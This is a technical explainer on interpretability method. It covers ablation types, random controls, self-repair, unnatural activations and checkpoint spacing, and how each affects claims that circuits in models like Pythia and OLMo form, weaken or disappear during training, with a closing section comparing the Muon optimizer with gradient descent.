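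The team used brackets to test the change of function that the coefficients had suggested. At step 8,500, one of the first-layer multigram heads handled a mixed set of combinations. By the end of training, ablating it mainly harmed the prediction of closing brackets, as did ablating a particular head in the second layer. The team then ablated the first-layer multigram heads only in the input to that second-layer head, leaving their other effects intact. With this ablation, loss on nested brackets rose from about the time the coefficients had suggested for the change. By the end of training, the ablation had little effect on unnested brackets.

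## Using ablations to tell removal from reduced influence

A small effect like the one on unnested brackets is hard to interpret. The ablated heads may have lost the function, or they may still have it in a weaker form. They may even have it at full strength, while another mechanism has become strong enough to do the job without them. To tell these cases apart, researchers can use activation swapping, conflict tests and two kinds of ablation:

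- *Knock-out* ablates the old mechanism and leaves everything else running.
- *Keep-only* ablates the other mechanisms and leaves the old one running.

### One steady change, three curves

Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and two mechanisms, A and B, each add to the logit of the right one. With only two answers, the logit is the gap in log probability between them, and the probability of the right answer is

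p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

Between early and late training, mechanism A's contribution falls linearly from 6 to 1, while mechanism B's rises linearly from 1 to 6. The total is always 7, so the network's ordinary answers never change. On a conflict test, the mechanisms push in opposite directions, so the logit of A's answer is A's contribution minus B's.

| Progress of the change | A | B | A's share of the logit | Drop in probability when A is removed | Probability of A's answer on the conflict test |
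|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 1 | 86% | 0.268 | 0.993 |
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 71% | 0.118 | 0.953 |
| 40% | 4 | 3 | 57% | 0.047 | 0.731 |
| 60% | 3 | 4 | 43% | 0.017 | 0.269 |
| 80% | 2 | 5 | 29% | 0.006 | 0.047 |
| 100% | 1 | 6 | 14% | 0.002 | 0.007 |

The last three columns describe the same steady process. A's share falls in a straight line. The drop in probability shrinks by more than 80% in the first 40% of the period, because B alone soon makes the right answer almost certain. A researcher who plotted only this drop would think A was nearly gone by the halfway point, when it still has more than half its original strength. The conflict test changes slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, with nearly half of its swing in the middle fifth of the period. A researcher who recorded only which answer the network preferred would see the whole change as a single abrupt switch.

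The curves differ because probability is not proportional to the logit. In logits, the conflict result falls in a straight line from 5 to −5. The necessity formula from the first section also uses logits, and here it gives A's share, A / (A + B). Swapping A's output reverses its push and leaves B − A, so sufficiency gives the same share. Measuring in logits therefore removes two of the three appearances, but it doesn't yet show what happened to A.

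### Outweighed, weakened or gone

A's share can also fall to 14% if A stays at 6 while B grows to 36, since 6/42 is about 14%. The next table compares this case with the one above and with a third, in which A has disappeared and B contributes all 7.

| Test at the end of training | Outweighed (A = 6, B = 36) | Weakened (A = 1, B = 6) | Gone (A = 0, B = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity of A | 14% | 14% | 0% |
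| Drop in probability when A is removed | under 0.001 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Probability of A's answer on the conflict test | under 0.001 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |
| Probability of the right answer with only A | 0.998 | 0.731 | 0.5 |

Only the keep-only test clearly separates all three cases. A conflict test shows which mechanism determines the output, but the other could be strong, weak or absent. Repeating the conflict test with B ablated would also separate the cases, because it combines the two tests.

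Real networks give similarly mismatched results. Singh and colleagues ran both kinds of ablation on the finished network from their clamping study, which had eight heads in its second layer. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, yet when they removed the other seven instead, the network still reached 98%. The weaker heads together could make up for the loss of the strongest one, and removing any one of them had almost no effect, even though some performed well alone. Heads that attended more strongly to the right label also performed better alone, a pattern that removing single heads did not reveal.

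They found the same redundancy in the first layer, where each of three previous-token heads was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. They warn that knock-outs alone can lead researchers to dismiss parts of a network that do perform a function. Across checkpoints, this could make a mechanism appear to decline when it hasn't. If it spread from one head to several, the original head would become less necessary while the mechanism itself got stronger.

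Keep-only tests have the opposite weakness. They can fail even when a mechanism is still present, because it may need general support from the rest of the network. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) kept a circuit's features in an image model and ablated everything else. The output was close to what it was with everything ablated, and no better than with a random circuit of the same size. The paper then restored outside features, most active first. With about 3–4% of these back, the real circuit almost fully recovered, while the random circuit barely recovered however many were restored. A failed keep-only test is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism is gone. It is usually better to ablate only the known competing mechanisms, or to restore the support in stages and compare the result with a random circuit.

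### Falling necessity in OLMo-2

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) provides the clearest recent case of a language-model circuit losing importance late in training. The paper studies ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Eight are from the main training stage, and two are from final annealing runs, in which the developers trained on about 51 billion tokens of curated text while lowering the learning rate.

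One of their six tasks is indirect-object identification, the John-and-Mary task that Tigges and colleagues also studied. For each example, an automated method ranked the attention heads and neuron layers by estimated importance and kept a fixed percentage. The task circuit consisted of the components that recurred in at least 95% of the examples. Li and Subramani then set the circuit's outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from a random set of components outside it, with the same number of heads and neuron layers:

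necessity beyond control = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after circuit ablation) / accuracy of the intact model

With the top 30% of components, this figure was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, but only 9–13% after annealing. At first glance, the model seems to have stopped relying on a circuit during a short final phase.

However, the result doesn't show that the old mechanism was removed. The team also measured reuse, the average share of each example's own circuit that belongs to the task circuit. For this task, with the top 10% of components, reuse was 19–26% for most of the main stage and 7% after annealing. The annealed model may rely on components that vary more from sentence to sentence, many of which the shared task circuit would leave out. It may also have gained backup components. In either case, removing the shared components would do less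 damage even if the old mechanism still worked.

A separate experiment on the finished model Gemma-2-2B shows that a list of shared components can be misleading. Li and Subramani ablated features, which are directions in the model's activity found by another network. Ablating the 256 features that most examples had in common left accuracy on indirect-object identification at 100%, but ablating each example's own most important features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples.

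### What a random ablation controls for

The random control matters a great deal in a model as small as OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 heads and neuron layers. On a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, the annealed models scored 93–98%. Ablating the larger circuit, taken from the top 30% of components, reduced this to 28–30%, but ablating random sets of the same size reduced it to 38–63%. For the smaller circuit, from the top 10%, random ablation did as much damage as ablating the circuit. Without the control, a researcher would have credited the circuit with an effect that almost any set of components that size could have produced.

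The comparison can also show a clear difference. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated four induction heads in another open model, OLMoE, and compared them with random heads from the same layers. Ablating the induction heads had 7.5 times as large an effect on the model's top prediction as ablating the random heads, measured on ordinary web text at places where induction predicts the next token.

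But a circuit isn't necessarily specific to its task just because ablating it does more damage than a random control. In five finished models, Li and Subramani compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating the circuits of five other tasks. For circuits made of heads and neuron layers, one of their two discovery methods gave an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points. For circuits made of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. The coarser circuits probably contain many general-purpose parts, such as neuron layers that every task needs. So if an old circuit is still necessary at the end of training, its old mechanism may no longer work. The model may need the circuit's general-purpose parts for other reasons.

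### Activations that never occur naturally

An ablation can also do damage by putting the network in a state it never reaches on real inputs. The simplest ablation sets a component's output to zero, which may be far from anything the component normally produces. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives the example of a direction in which activity is always strongly positive and hardly varies. Later parts of the network may rely on it as a constant. Setting it to zero does serious damage, even though the direction contains almost no information about the input. Replacing it with a typical value would do little harm.

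Replacing an output with its average avoids this problem, but as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, it removes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. The frequency mechanism in the invented network A favours the same common name on every prompt. Replacing its output with the average would leave that effect intact, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the mechanism no longer did anything. For a mechanism like this, the researcher has to either average over inputs on which it behaves differently or use zero ablation and accept its risks. In Li and Subramani's finished models the choice made little difference, with a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops from zero and average ablation of the coarser circuits.

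Activation swapping uses real activations, but it can combine them in ways that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such unnatural states with three common methods. The paper also constructs a small network that shows why this can matter. The network has three hidden units and outputs "class A" if their activations sum to a positive number. Natural inputs from class A activate either the first or the second unit but never the third, and those from class B activate none.

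To turn B into A, they add the average difference between the two classes to an input from class B. For one of the two possible B inputs, this raises the total from 0 to 0.5 and the network outputs "A", as intended. But the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, through a pathway the network never uses for natural inputs. When they move the altered activations back into the range of natural class A activations, the third unit becomes inactive and the network no longer outputs "A".

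A researcher looking for remnants of an old mechanism could easily be misled, because a late checkpoint might respond to swapped-in activations through a pathway that plays no part in its normal behaviour. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range, testing it in many contexts, and checking whether it switches on units that are otherwise inactive. Conflict tests avoid this problem inside the network because they change only the input, but the input itself may still be unusual, as in the tests that pair a familiar character with another character's label.

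### When other components compensate

Even with natural activations, a knock-out can understate what a mechanism was doing, because later components respond to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. They also found that late neuron layers normally push down the most likely token. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and would be an obvious explanation for backups.

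*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation for individual attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit. If researchers replace that output and the logit falls by less than the direct effect, other parts of the model have compensated for the rest. The researchers found this self-repair across several model families and many model sizes, including for heads in the last layer. The repair was usually incomplete and varied from one token to the next.

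In the worked example, suppose later components replace 0.8 of the 1.0 that A contributes at the end of training. Knocking out A then lowers the logit by only 0.2, so A's necessity appears to be 3%, although A normally supplies 14% of the logit. Compensation can also make A's contribution look too large when B is ablated. If A becomes more active in response, the result shows what A can do without B, which may be more than it normally does.

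One remedy is to hold the rest of the network fixed. When Singh and colleagues tested whether first-layer heads still contributed directly to the output, they kept the second layer's attention patterns and values as they were in an ordinary run, so the second layer couldn't respond to the ablation. This makes the comparison between early and late checkpoints fairer, but it doesn't solve saturation. If a network has 99.99% accuracy, a loss of 0.01 percentage points is equally consistent with a contribution that has weakened and one that has disappeared.

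Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help explain why performance stayed stable as individual heads lost their functions during training. This is plausible, but self-repair happens within a single run of a model with fixed weights, whereas a head that takes over a function across billions of training tokens does so through changes to its weights. Finding backup heads at one checkpoint therefore doesn't show that they later took over.

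### Following a circuit or finding it again

To ablate a circuit at several checkpoints, a researcher has to decide which components belong to it. One option is to choose a set of components at one checkpoint and ablate the same set at the others. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) does this with sixteen heads that detect repeated tokens in OLMo-2 models. At its first checkpoint, the 1-billion-parameter model slightly preferred a label that recurred in the prompt, by a margin of 0.11. Ablating the heads changed the margin to −1.96, so the preference already depended on them at that point.

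The same heads had a less stable role on prompts where no label recurred and the model was supposed to withhold an answer. Early in the training of the 7-billion-parameter model, knocking them out made it give a label more often, but by the end of training it made the model give one less often. A researcher who recorded only that the heads still mattered would have missed this reversal.

Following a fixed set of components is the right way to learn what became of them, but it can't show where a function went. Searching for the circuit again at every checkpoint, as Tigges and colleagues did, finds new components, but a search nearly always returns some circuit. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) searched for circuits in Pythia-1.4B as it trained on arithmetic tasks that it initially did badly. Even before this training,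 the circuits reproduced more than 77% of the model's behaviour on every task. A circuit can faithfully reproduce a model's wrong answers, so finding one at a checkpoint doesn't show that the model can do the task. Tigges and colleagues consider circuits from checkpoints with poor performance generally not meaningful.

The amount of change also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. In the arithmetic experiments, connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components themselves. A mechanism could therefore be rewired while a list of its heads stayed almost the same.

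The search method adds further uncertainty. Li and Subramani ran two methods on the same finished models. The two methods' circuits of heads and neuron layers for the same task shared only 23% of the components that appeared in either, whereas a single method's circuits for different tasks shared 56%. If a search at a later checkpoint returns different components, some of the difference could come from the search itself. Repeating the search on fresh examples at the same checkpoint estimates this noise, as Wilam's duplicate measurements did for neurons.

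The two options work best together. The researcher finds the circuit at an early checkpoint and at a late one, then ablates both sets at every checkpoint in between. Yao and colleagues did part of this for verb agreement in pythia-1b by scoring the same heads throughout training. Testing whether L15 H7 could still support agreement at the end would require ablating L13 H7 and L15 H2 and checking whether any agreement remained.

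### What would show true removal

A mechanism can have no visible effect and still be recoverable. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) demonstrated this in *Hidden, Not Deleted* with small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They trained the networks to stop reconstructing one feature, B, and measured how often B's output was higher for an input that contained B than for one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

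In one set of 30 networks, the score was 0.85 before this training. When they trained only the output side, the score fell to 0.50. Restoring a single number, the bias of B's output, brought it back to 0.82. The networks still carried the signal for B, but below the level at which the output responds. When they also trained the part that compresses the inputs, at the same learning rate, restoring the bias left the score at 0.50. A simple classifier reading the four numbers scored 0.51, but more flexible classifiers still detected traces of B.

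One attempted repair made B's output larger without restoring the ability to detect B. The output rose even more on inputs without B than on inputs with it, so testing only inputs with B would have wrongly indicated recovery. Tests for a lost mechanism therefore need to include inputs that should not activate it.

For a mechanism in a larger network, the following results together would make a strong case for removal:

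- Knocking out the old components has no effect on the logit beyond that of a matched random ablation, even when the new mechanism is also ablated and the rest of the network can't compensate.
- With the new mechanism ablated and general support left in place, performance is at chance, and conflict tests show no preference for the old mechanism's answer.
- Swapping the old components' outputs between partner inputs, within their natural range, doesn't move the answer towards the partner's.
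- A new search, repeated on fresh examples, doesn't find the same function in other components.
- Restoring a bias or a few output weights from an earlier checkpoint doesn't bring back the old behaviour selectively.

These are all negative results, so the researcher also has to show that the tests could have detected the mechanism. The obvious way is to run them on an earlier checkpoint where the mechanism is known to work. If keep-only recovers the behaviour there but leaves the late checkpoint at chance, the two results together are much better evidence of removal than either alone.

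## How checkpoint spacing and the time axis shape what is seen

Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one can show that a mechanism has disappeared, but not how quickly. If the readings at two checkpoints are 0% and 100% of the total change, they show only that the transition was shorter than the interval between them. It could have taken a single step or nearly the whole interval. On a plot, the slope of the line between the two readings depends on how often checkpoints were saved.

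### From 7% to 70% in one interval

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* shows how much can depend on one interval. The paper follows attention heads through up to ten roughly log-spaced checkpoints in each of three models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The last of these uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Besides induction heads, the paper counts attention sinks, which are heads that attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Their share of all heads rose as follows:

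- Pythia 1B: 11% at 6 billion tokens, 46% at 80 billion and 58% at 300 billion, the end of training.
- OLMoE: 3.5% at 20 billion tokens, 42% at 104 billion, 51% at 419 billion and 76% at the end.
- OLMo 1B: none at 52 billion tokens, 7.4% at 117 billion, 70.3% at 264 billion, and 80.9% at 1,350 billion and at the end.

The paper calls the first two gradual ramps and the third a sharp phase transition, although its section on limitations concedes that the true change in OLMo could be sharper or smoother than the checkpoints suggest. A short calculation shows how smooth it could be. If a share f follows a logistic curve, ln(f/(1 − f)) rises in a straight line. It rises by 2 ln 9, or 4.39, between 10% and 90%, and by 3.39 between 7.4% and 70.3%. So

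transition width = 4.39 / 3.39 = 1.3 intervals

This assumes that the share of heads would eventually reach 100%, but OLMo's share levelled off at 80.9%. As fractions of that final value, the two readings are 9.1% and 86.9%, which gives a width of 1.05 intervals.

If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of tokens, it rises from 10% to 90% between about 119 billion and 280 billion tokens, a span of about 77,000 training steps. The same curve predicts 0.3 sinks among OLMo's 256 heads at 52 billion tokens, where the paper found none. A smooth rise therefore fits the data very well. A jump does too, because the 161 heads that became sinks in the 70,000 steps between the two checkpoints could have done so one at a time, about 435 steps apart, or all at once.

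Measuring one more checkpoint, at about step 87,000, could probably show whether the change was smooth or a single jump. The smooth curve predicts that 40% of heads are sinks at that step, while a single jump predicts either about 7% or about 70%. The paper describes its two checkpoints, at steps 56,000 and 126,000, as adjacent published ones. But in its *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which developed the model, announced checkpoints for every 1,000 steps, which would put 69 more between those two.

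The paper attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture, on the grounds that both trained on the same dataset, DCLM. But according to AI2's model card, OLMo 1B trained on Dolma 1.7. If so, the difference in shape may be real, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

### How many readings rule out a jump

If readings were exact, one checkpoint partway up would rule out a single jump from bottom to top, but noisy readings require more. Suppose a quantity rises from 0 to 1 along a logistic curve, and each reading has an independent random error of typical size σ. A researcher knows where the curve starts, ends and reaches its midpoint. She compares the true curve with a single step at the midpoint and picks whichever has the smaller sum of squared errors.

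Her chance of choosing wrongly depends on how far apart the two candidates are at the checkpoints:

D² = sum over checkpoints of (logistic value − step value)²

If D is four times σ, she chooses wrongly about 2% of the time. The table gives the largest error she can tolerate while keeping to that 2% rate when the checkpoints fall in the least helpful places.

| Checkpoints per transition width | D | Largest tolerable error, as a share of the total change |
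|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.83 | 21% |
| 16 | 1.18 | 30% |

One checkpoint per width is too few because the readings may fall at 10% and 90% of the rise, where a step and a smooth curve hardly differ. Two per width are enough if accuracy rises from 0% to 100% on a test of 100 questions, since the sampling error is at most 5 points. About eight are needed if accuracy rises only from 50% to 65% and each reading has an error of 3 points, a fifth of the total change.

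These figures are minimums because, in practice, the researcher has to estimate the midpoint and the width from the same readings. Errors at neighbouring checkpoints are also rarely independent, since she usually reuses the same test questions, and a reading halfway up the rise rules out a single jump but not two smaller ones. The small models for which Olsson and colleagues had around 40 checkpoints inside the induction transition easily meet this standard, but most of their large models have one checkpoint inside it and fall short.

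### Thinning a daily record

Developmental psychologists have measured how quickly the apparent course of learning changes as observations become less frequent. For *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (2008), Adolph, Robinson and colleagues asked the parents of 11 infants to record every day whether the child had performed each of 32 motor skills, such as sitting, crawling and standing. This gave 261 usable records, each tracking one skill in one child. They then thinned the records to simulate observation at intervals of 2 to 31 days, trying every possible starting day and assuming that nothing changed between observations.

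In the daily records, most skills came and went before they became stable. One infant switched between standing and not standing 21 times. Only 15.7% of the records showed a single abrupt change, but 92.7% appeared to show one with monthly observation.

| Observation | Average number of switches seen |
|---|---|
| Daily | 11.7 |
| Weekly | 2.5 |
| Monthly | 1.2 |

Sensitivity to these switches fell most steeply at the start. In a later article, *Sampling Development*, Adolph and Robinson (2011) report that observing every second day instead of daily cut it from 100% to 57%.

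Sparse observation also made estimates of a skill's onset less accurate. At 30-day intervals, the estimates were off by 15 days on average, and 59% were too late.

Sparse observations make a yes-or-no record look more abrupt, but they tend to make a continuous quantity look smoother. Adolph and colleagues give the example of body length, which can grow by 1.65 centimetres in a day and then stay the same for days or weeks. Quarterly measurements turn these spurts into the smooth curves of a standard growth chart. Wide checkpoint spacing can therefore suggest abrupt formation, by making a head that crosses a threshold several times seem to switch on once, or gradual reweighting, by turning a series of jumps in a continuous score into a slope.

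Both kinds of error could affect the Pythia 1B data in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*. The paper measures how varied the outputs are from L4 H4, the model's leading induction head. This score was 2.6, 27, 13 and 48 at four successive checkpoints. Without the third checkpoint, the score would seem to rise steadily.

The paper also dates the first induction heads in this model to about 6 billion tokens, the first checkpoint in its main series where any head passes a score of 50 for attention to the right position relative to other positions. The previous checkpoint in that series is at 1.1 billion tokens. But a separate calibration in the same paper includes step 1,000, at about 2.1 billion tokens, where the strongest head already scores 125. The 6 billion figure therefore seems too late. The paper claims that varied outputs come well before induction, but part of that lead could come from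 the gap between checkpoints.

Dates can also be late because a model's outputs depend on its readout, the matrix that turns the final state into a score for each token, and training has to shape the readout too. Denser checkpoints would not fix this. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) took Pythia-1B's final state at step 1,000 after "The keys to the cabinet" and found that it favored "is" with the readout from that checkpoint but "are" with the readout from the end of training. The paper also found that a simple classifier could tell from such states whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's outputs showed it. The rise in agreement accuracy that Yao and colleagues measured between steps 512 and 2,000 may therefore partly reflect changes in the readout.

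### Linear and logarithmic axes

Equal distances on a linear axis represent equal numbers of steps, and on a logarithmic axis equal ratios. The slope on a logarithmic axis is the ordinary slope multiplied by time:

dy/d(ln t) = t × dy/dt

The same rate of change per step therefore looks 100 times steeper at step 100,000 than at step 1,000. The next table shows how much of each axis several changes would take up on a plot of Pythia's training from step 1 to step 143,000.

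| Change | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Induction window, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens | 0.8% | 6% |
| Reorganisation of the readout, steps 512 to 1,600 | 0.8% | 10% |
| Rise of L13 H7 in pythia-1b, at least steps 5,000 to 50,000 | at least 31% | at least 19% |
| Growth at a constant rate throughout, from 10% to 90% | 80% | 19% |

The number of training tokens doubles during the induction window, which takes up less than 1% of Pythia's run. On a linear axis the window looks like a vertical line at the left edge, while on a logarithmic axis it has a visible slope. Growth at a constant rate is a straight line on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis it looks like a long flat stretch followed by a late surge. A reader who sees only the logarithmic plot could easily mistake this steady growth for a phase change.

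The choice of checkpoints also affects which changes are visible. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Five of them fall in the first 512 steps and none between steps 96,000 and 143,000, so anything that happened in the last third of training would appear as a single change. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* instead uses a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and omits the extra early ones. In pythia-1b, that spacing would hide how the first agreement heads formed, since they became important between steps 512 and 1,000.

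Some methods need evenly spaced checkpoints. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026), for example, tests whether a model's recent weight changes predict its next ones. Its Pythia measurements start at step 7,000, after the classic window for induction-head formation.

### Abrupt compared with what?

Even with plenty of checkpoints, the width of a transition has to be judged against some reference, and attention sinks show how much the choice of reference matters. In the "gradual" model, Pythia 1B, their share rose from 19% to 80% of its final value between steps 3,000 and 38,000. In the "sharp" model, OLMo 1B, it rose from 9% to 87% of its final value between steps 56,000 and 126,000. Both models trained on about 2.1 million tokens per step.

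| Measured in | Pythia 1B, "gradual" | OLMo 1B, "sharp" |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer steps | 35,000 | at most 70,000 |
| Tokens | 73 billion | at most 147 billion |
| Growth in total tokens seen | 12.7-fold | at most 2.3-fold |
| Share of the run | 24% | at most 4.8% |

These readings can't show that OLMo changed faster per step or per token. It changed faster only relative to the training already completed or the total length of training, so the paper's contrast between the two shapes is a claim about proportions.

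Training steps are the natural unit for the theory of saddles, which describes how the weights change from one update to the next, but the amount of data in a step varies between models. Counting tokens shows how much text the model needed and allows comparisons between runs with different batch sizes.

The share of the run is the least informative measure about mechanisms, because it depends on when the developers stop training. A window of 2.5 billion tokens takes up 0.8% of Pythia's training, 0.08% of OLMo 1B's and 0.05% of OLMoE's. The same event would look ten times as abrupt by this measure if the developers trained ten times as long. The share is still useful for planning how often to inspect a model during a run of known length.

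A comparison with the preceding plateau avoids this problem. For a single mode in the two-layer linear network, the two formulas derived earlier give

transition width / half-rise time = ln(81) / ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

This ratio doesn't depend on the unit of time, because the learning rate cancels out. For a mode of strength 3, it is 0.2 when the starting value u₀ is one billionth and 1.3 when u₀ is 0.1. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues sampled most densely, the induction transition ran from about 1 billion to 3 billion tokens, so it lasted about as long as the wait before its midpoint. Its 10–90% width must be somewhat shorter. By this measure, induction heads form much less abruptly than the step that appears in the limit of tiny initial weights.

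The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on a choice of when the wait began. If a circuit becomes useful only after another has formed, its wait may not start at step 0. Before the induction transition, the loss was already falling, so there was no plateau in the strict sense. It is safest to report the width in steps and tokens, state the batch size, and add the ratio where the starting point is clear.

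### Where public checkpoints are sparse

Researchers who can't afford to train a large model depend on the checkpoints its developers chose to publish. Most model families have few checkpoints from the first few billion tokens, when induction heads typically form. He et al. surveyed model families because they needed several checkpoints around step 1,000, and they rejected most of them for similar reasons.

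| Model family | Public checkpoints | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Step 0, powers of two up to 512, then every 1,000 steps | Only step 1,000 between 512 and 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | Announced for every 1,000 steps | Before step 1,000 |
| OLMoE | From step 5,000 | First 20 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 7B | Several before step 1,000, including 150, 600 and 700 | Steps 150 to 600 |
| Olmo 3 | Step 0, then from step 1,000 | Steps 0 to 1,000 |
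| TinyLlama | From step 5,000 | First 10 billion tokens |
| SmolLM3 | Every 40,000 steps | About 94 billion tokens between checkpoints |

OLMoE already had at least five strong induction heads at its first public checkpoint, so the public checkpoints can't show how those heads formed. In SmolLM3, the gap between two checkpoints is nearly 40 times as long as the classic induction transition.

Pythia is better at the start, but its checkpoints are sparse where much of the change happens. Its early checkpoints are close together in steps, and its late ones are close together in proportion, with step 100,000 only 1% further into training than step 99,000. Between steps 512 and 2,000, each checkpoint is about twice as far into training as the last. Agreement accuracy in pythia-1b rose in that gap, and the readout reorganised between steps 512 and 1,600 in all three Pythia models that He and colleagues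 studied. Only one public checkpoint falls strictly between those two steps.

### Retraining with denser saving

If no checkpoints were saved during the change, a researcher can load the last one before it, resume training and save more often. For the gap in Pythia, this would take 1,488 steps, or about 1% of the original run, and saving every 20 steps would provide about 74 new checkpoints. Besides the weights, the researcher needs the original data order and the optimizer's internal state, which for optimizers such as Adam includes running averages of past gradients. The data order also needs checking. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* leaves out Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model because that model's public checkpoints might not match the published order.

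AI2 has done something similar for its OLMo 2 family. On the repository page, *OLMo*, AI2 promises checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, but the original release seems to have had one only every 10,000 steps early in the 1-billion-parameter model's training. After finishing the model, the developers retrained it from step 0 for 37,000 steps, or nearly 80 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. In the release notes, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, they warn that the rerun isn't identical to the original because training at this scale is not fully deterministic. They list four checkpoints that both runs have, at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so that researchers can compare the runs.

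The rerun should first be compared with the original run at a shared checkpoint. If they differ there, a transition may have shifted by a few hundred steps, and mixing readings from both runs could create a jump or reversal that occurs in neither. The rerun can still show how wide the transition is if all the readings come from it.

Adolph and Robinson recommend a similar sequence for studies of children, with sparse observation to find the period of change and then dense observation within it. They explain that the engineers' rule for sampling sound, at least two samples per cycle of the highest frequency, doesn't help because development isn't a repeating wave. Adolph and colleagues add that dense observation should begin before the apparent onset, since sparse records tend to date the onset late. For a model, that means resuming training from at least one checkpoint before the first visible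 sign of change.

With a dense record, the researcher can also test whether the estimated transition width depends on checkpoint spacing, by discarding every second checkpoint, estimating the width again, and repeating. If the estimate stays about the same until few checkpoints remain, it reflects how the network changed. If it roughly doubles each time the spacing doubles, even at the finest spacing, it reflects only the gap between checkpoints, and the true change is faster than the record can show.

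## Whether sharpness persists across seeds, data and optimizers

Even a perfect record of one training run shows only how wide a transition was in that run. The same circuit might form more slowly with different data, a different seed or a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). The optimizer matters most for the theory, because the account of learning as movement from one saddle point to another assumes plain gradient descent, and developers train large models with other optimizers.

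### Learning every mode at once

One of these rules is Muon. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, with strong and weak directions, and plain gradient descent moves furthest along the strong ones. Muon moves equally far along all of them. If the gradient, combined with recent gradients, factors as G = USVᵀ, where S holds the strengths, Muon discards S:

change in weights = −(learning rate) × UVᵀ

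Exact factoring at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates it. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyse a simplified form called spectral gradient descent, which factors exactly and ignores past gradients. In the two-layer linear network, both layers' weights for a mode then grow at a constant rate from near zero, and the learned strength is their product:

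u(t) = t², until it reaches s

All modes rise together, and a mode of strength s finishes at time √s, so the weakest finishes first. For the earlier example with strengths of 3 and 1, the loss starts at 5.0, passes 2.0 when the weak mode is complete, and reaches zero at time 1.7. The loss does not plateau between the modes, whereas gradient descent from tiny initial weights learned the strong mode first and then stalled for more than five units of time.

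Time units aren't comparable between the two optimizers, so the ratio of transition width to half-rise time is a fairer comparison. This ratio is about 0.9 for every mode under spectral gradient descent, however small the initial weights, compared with 0.2 for the strong mode under gradient descent with u₀ = 10⁻⁹.

The team proves a similar result for attention without softmax. Gradient descent brings in one head at a time, while spectral gradient descent trains all heads at the same rate, so in these networks, at least, the staircase comes from the optimizer and not from the task. The proof assumes the heads start out aligned with the main directions in the data, but simulations without this assumption gave the same pattern. In a simulation with 20 heads and two directions to learn, gradient descent activated only as many heads as the task required, while the simplified Muon activated all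 20.

### Digits, pixels and cycles

To see whether this carries over to nonlinear networks, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small image classifier with the full version of Muon and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches. Each training image showed a handwritten digit and one bright pixel, whose position also revealed the label. In a conflict test, they paired each digit with the pixel position for a different digit.

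The two networks were trained on the same data, but the SGD network relied on the digit for much longer, while the Muon network began to use the pixel early and ended up favouring it. Whichever optimizer the team used, a simple classifier reading the last hidden layer could recover both the digit and the pixel throughout training. The team concludes that the digit lost influence because the pixel gained strength, which fits the gradual-reweighting reading.

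Their second experiment used a two-layer transformer with two heads per layer and no neurons. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed skips, so a skip of 3 gives 1, 4, 7, 2. Training included skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The SGD network handled the unseen skip of −2 nearly as well as the trained skip of 2, while the Muon network did badly on −2. One head dominated in the SGD network, while the Muon network used both more equally. To explain the difference, the team proposes that learning one head at a time makes related skips share a mechanism.

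This result is fragile. SGD lost its advantage when the team added neurons or layer normalisation, or switched to cross-entropy loss, and ordinary language models use all three. Adding neurons removed SGD's plateaus too. Muon also failed when each layer had only one head, so spreading the task over several heads can't be the whole explanation.

### What to expect from models trained with Muon

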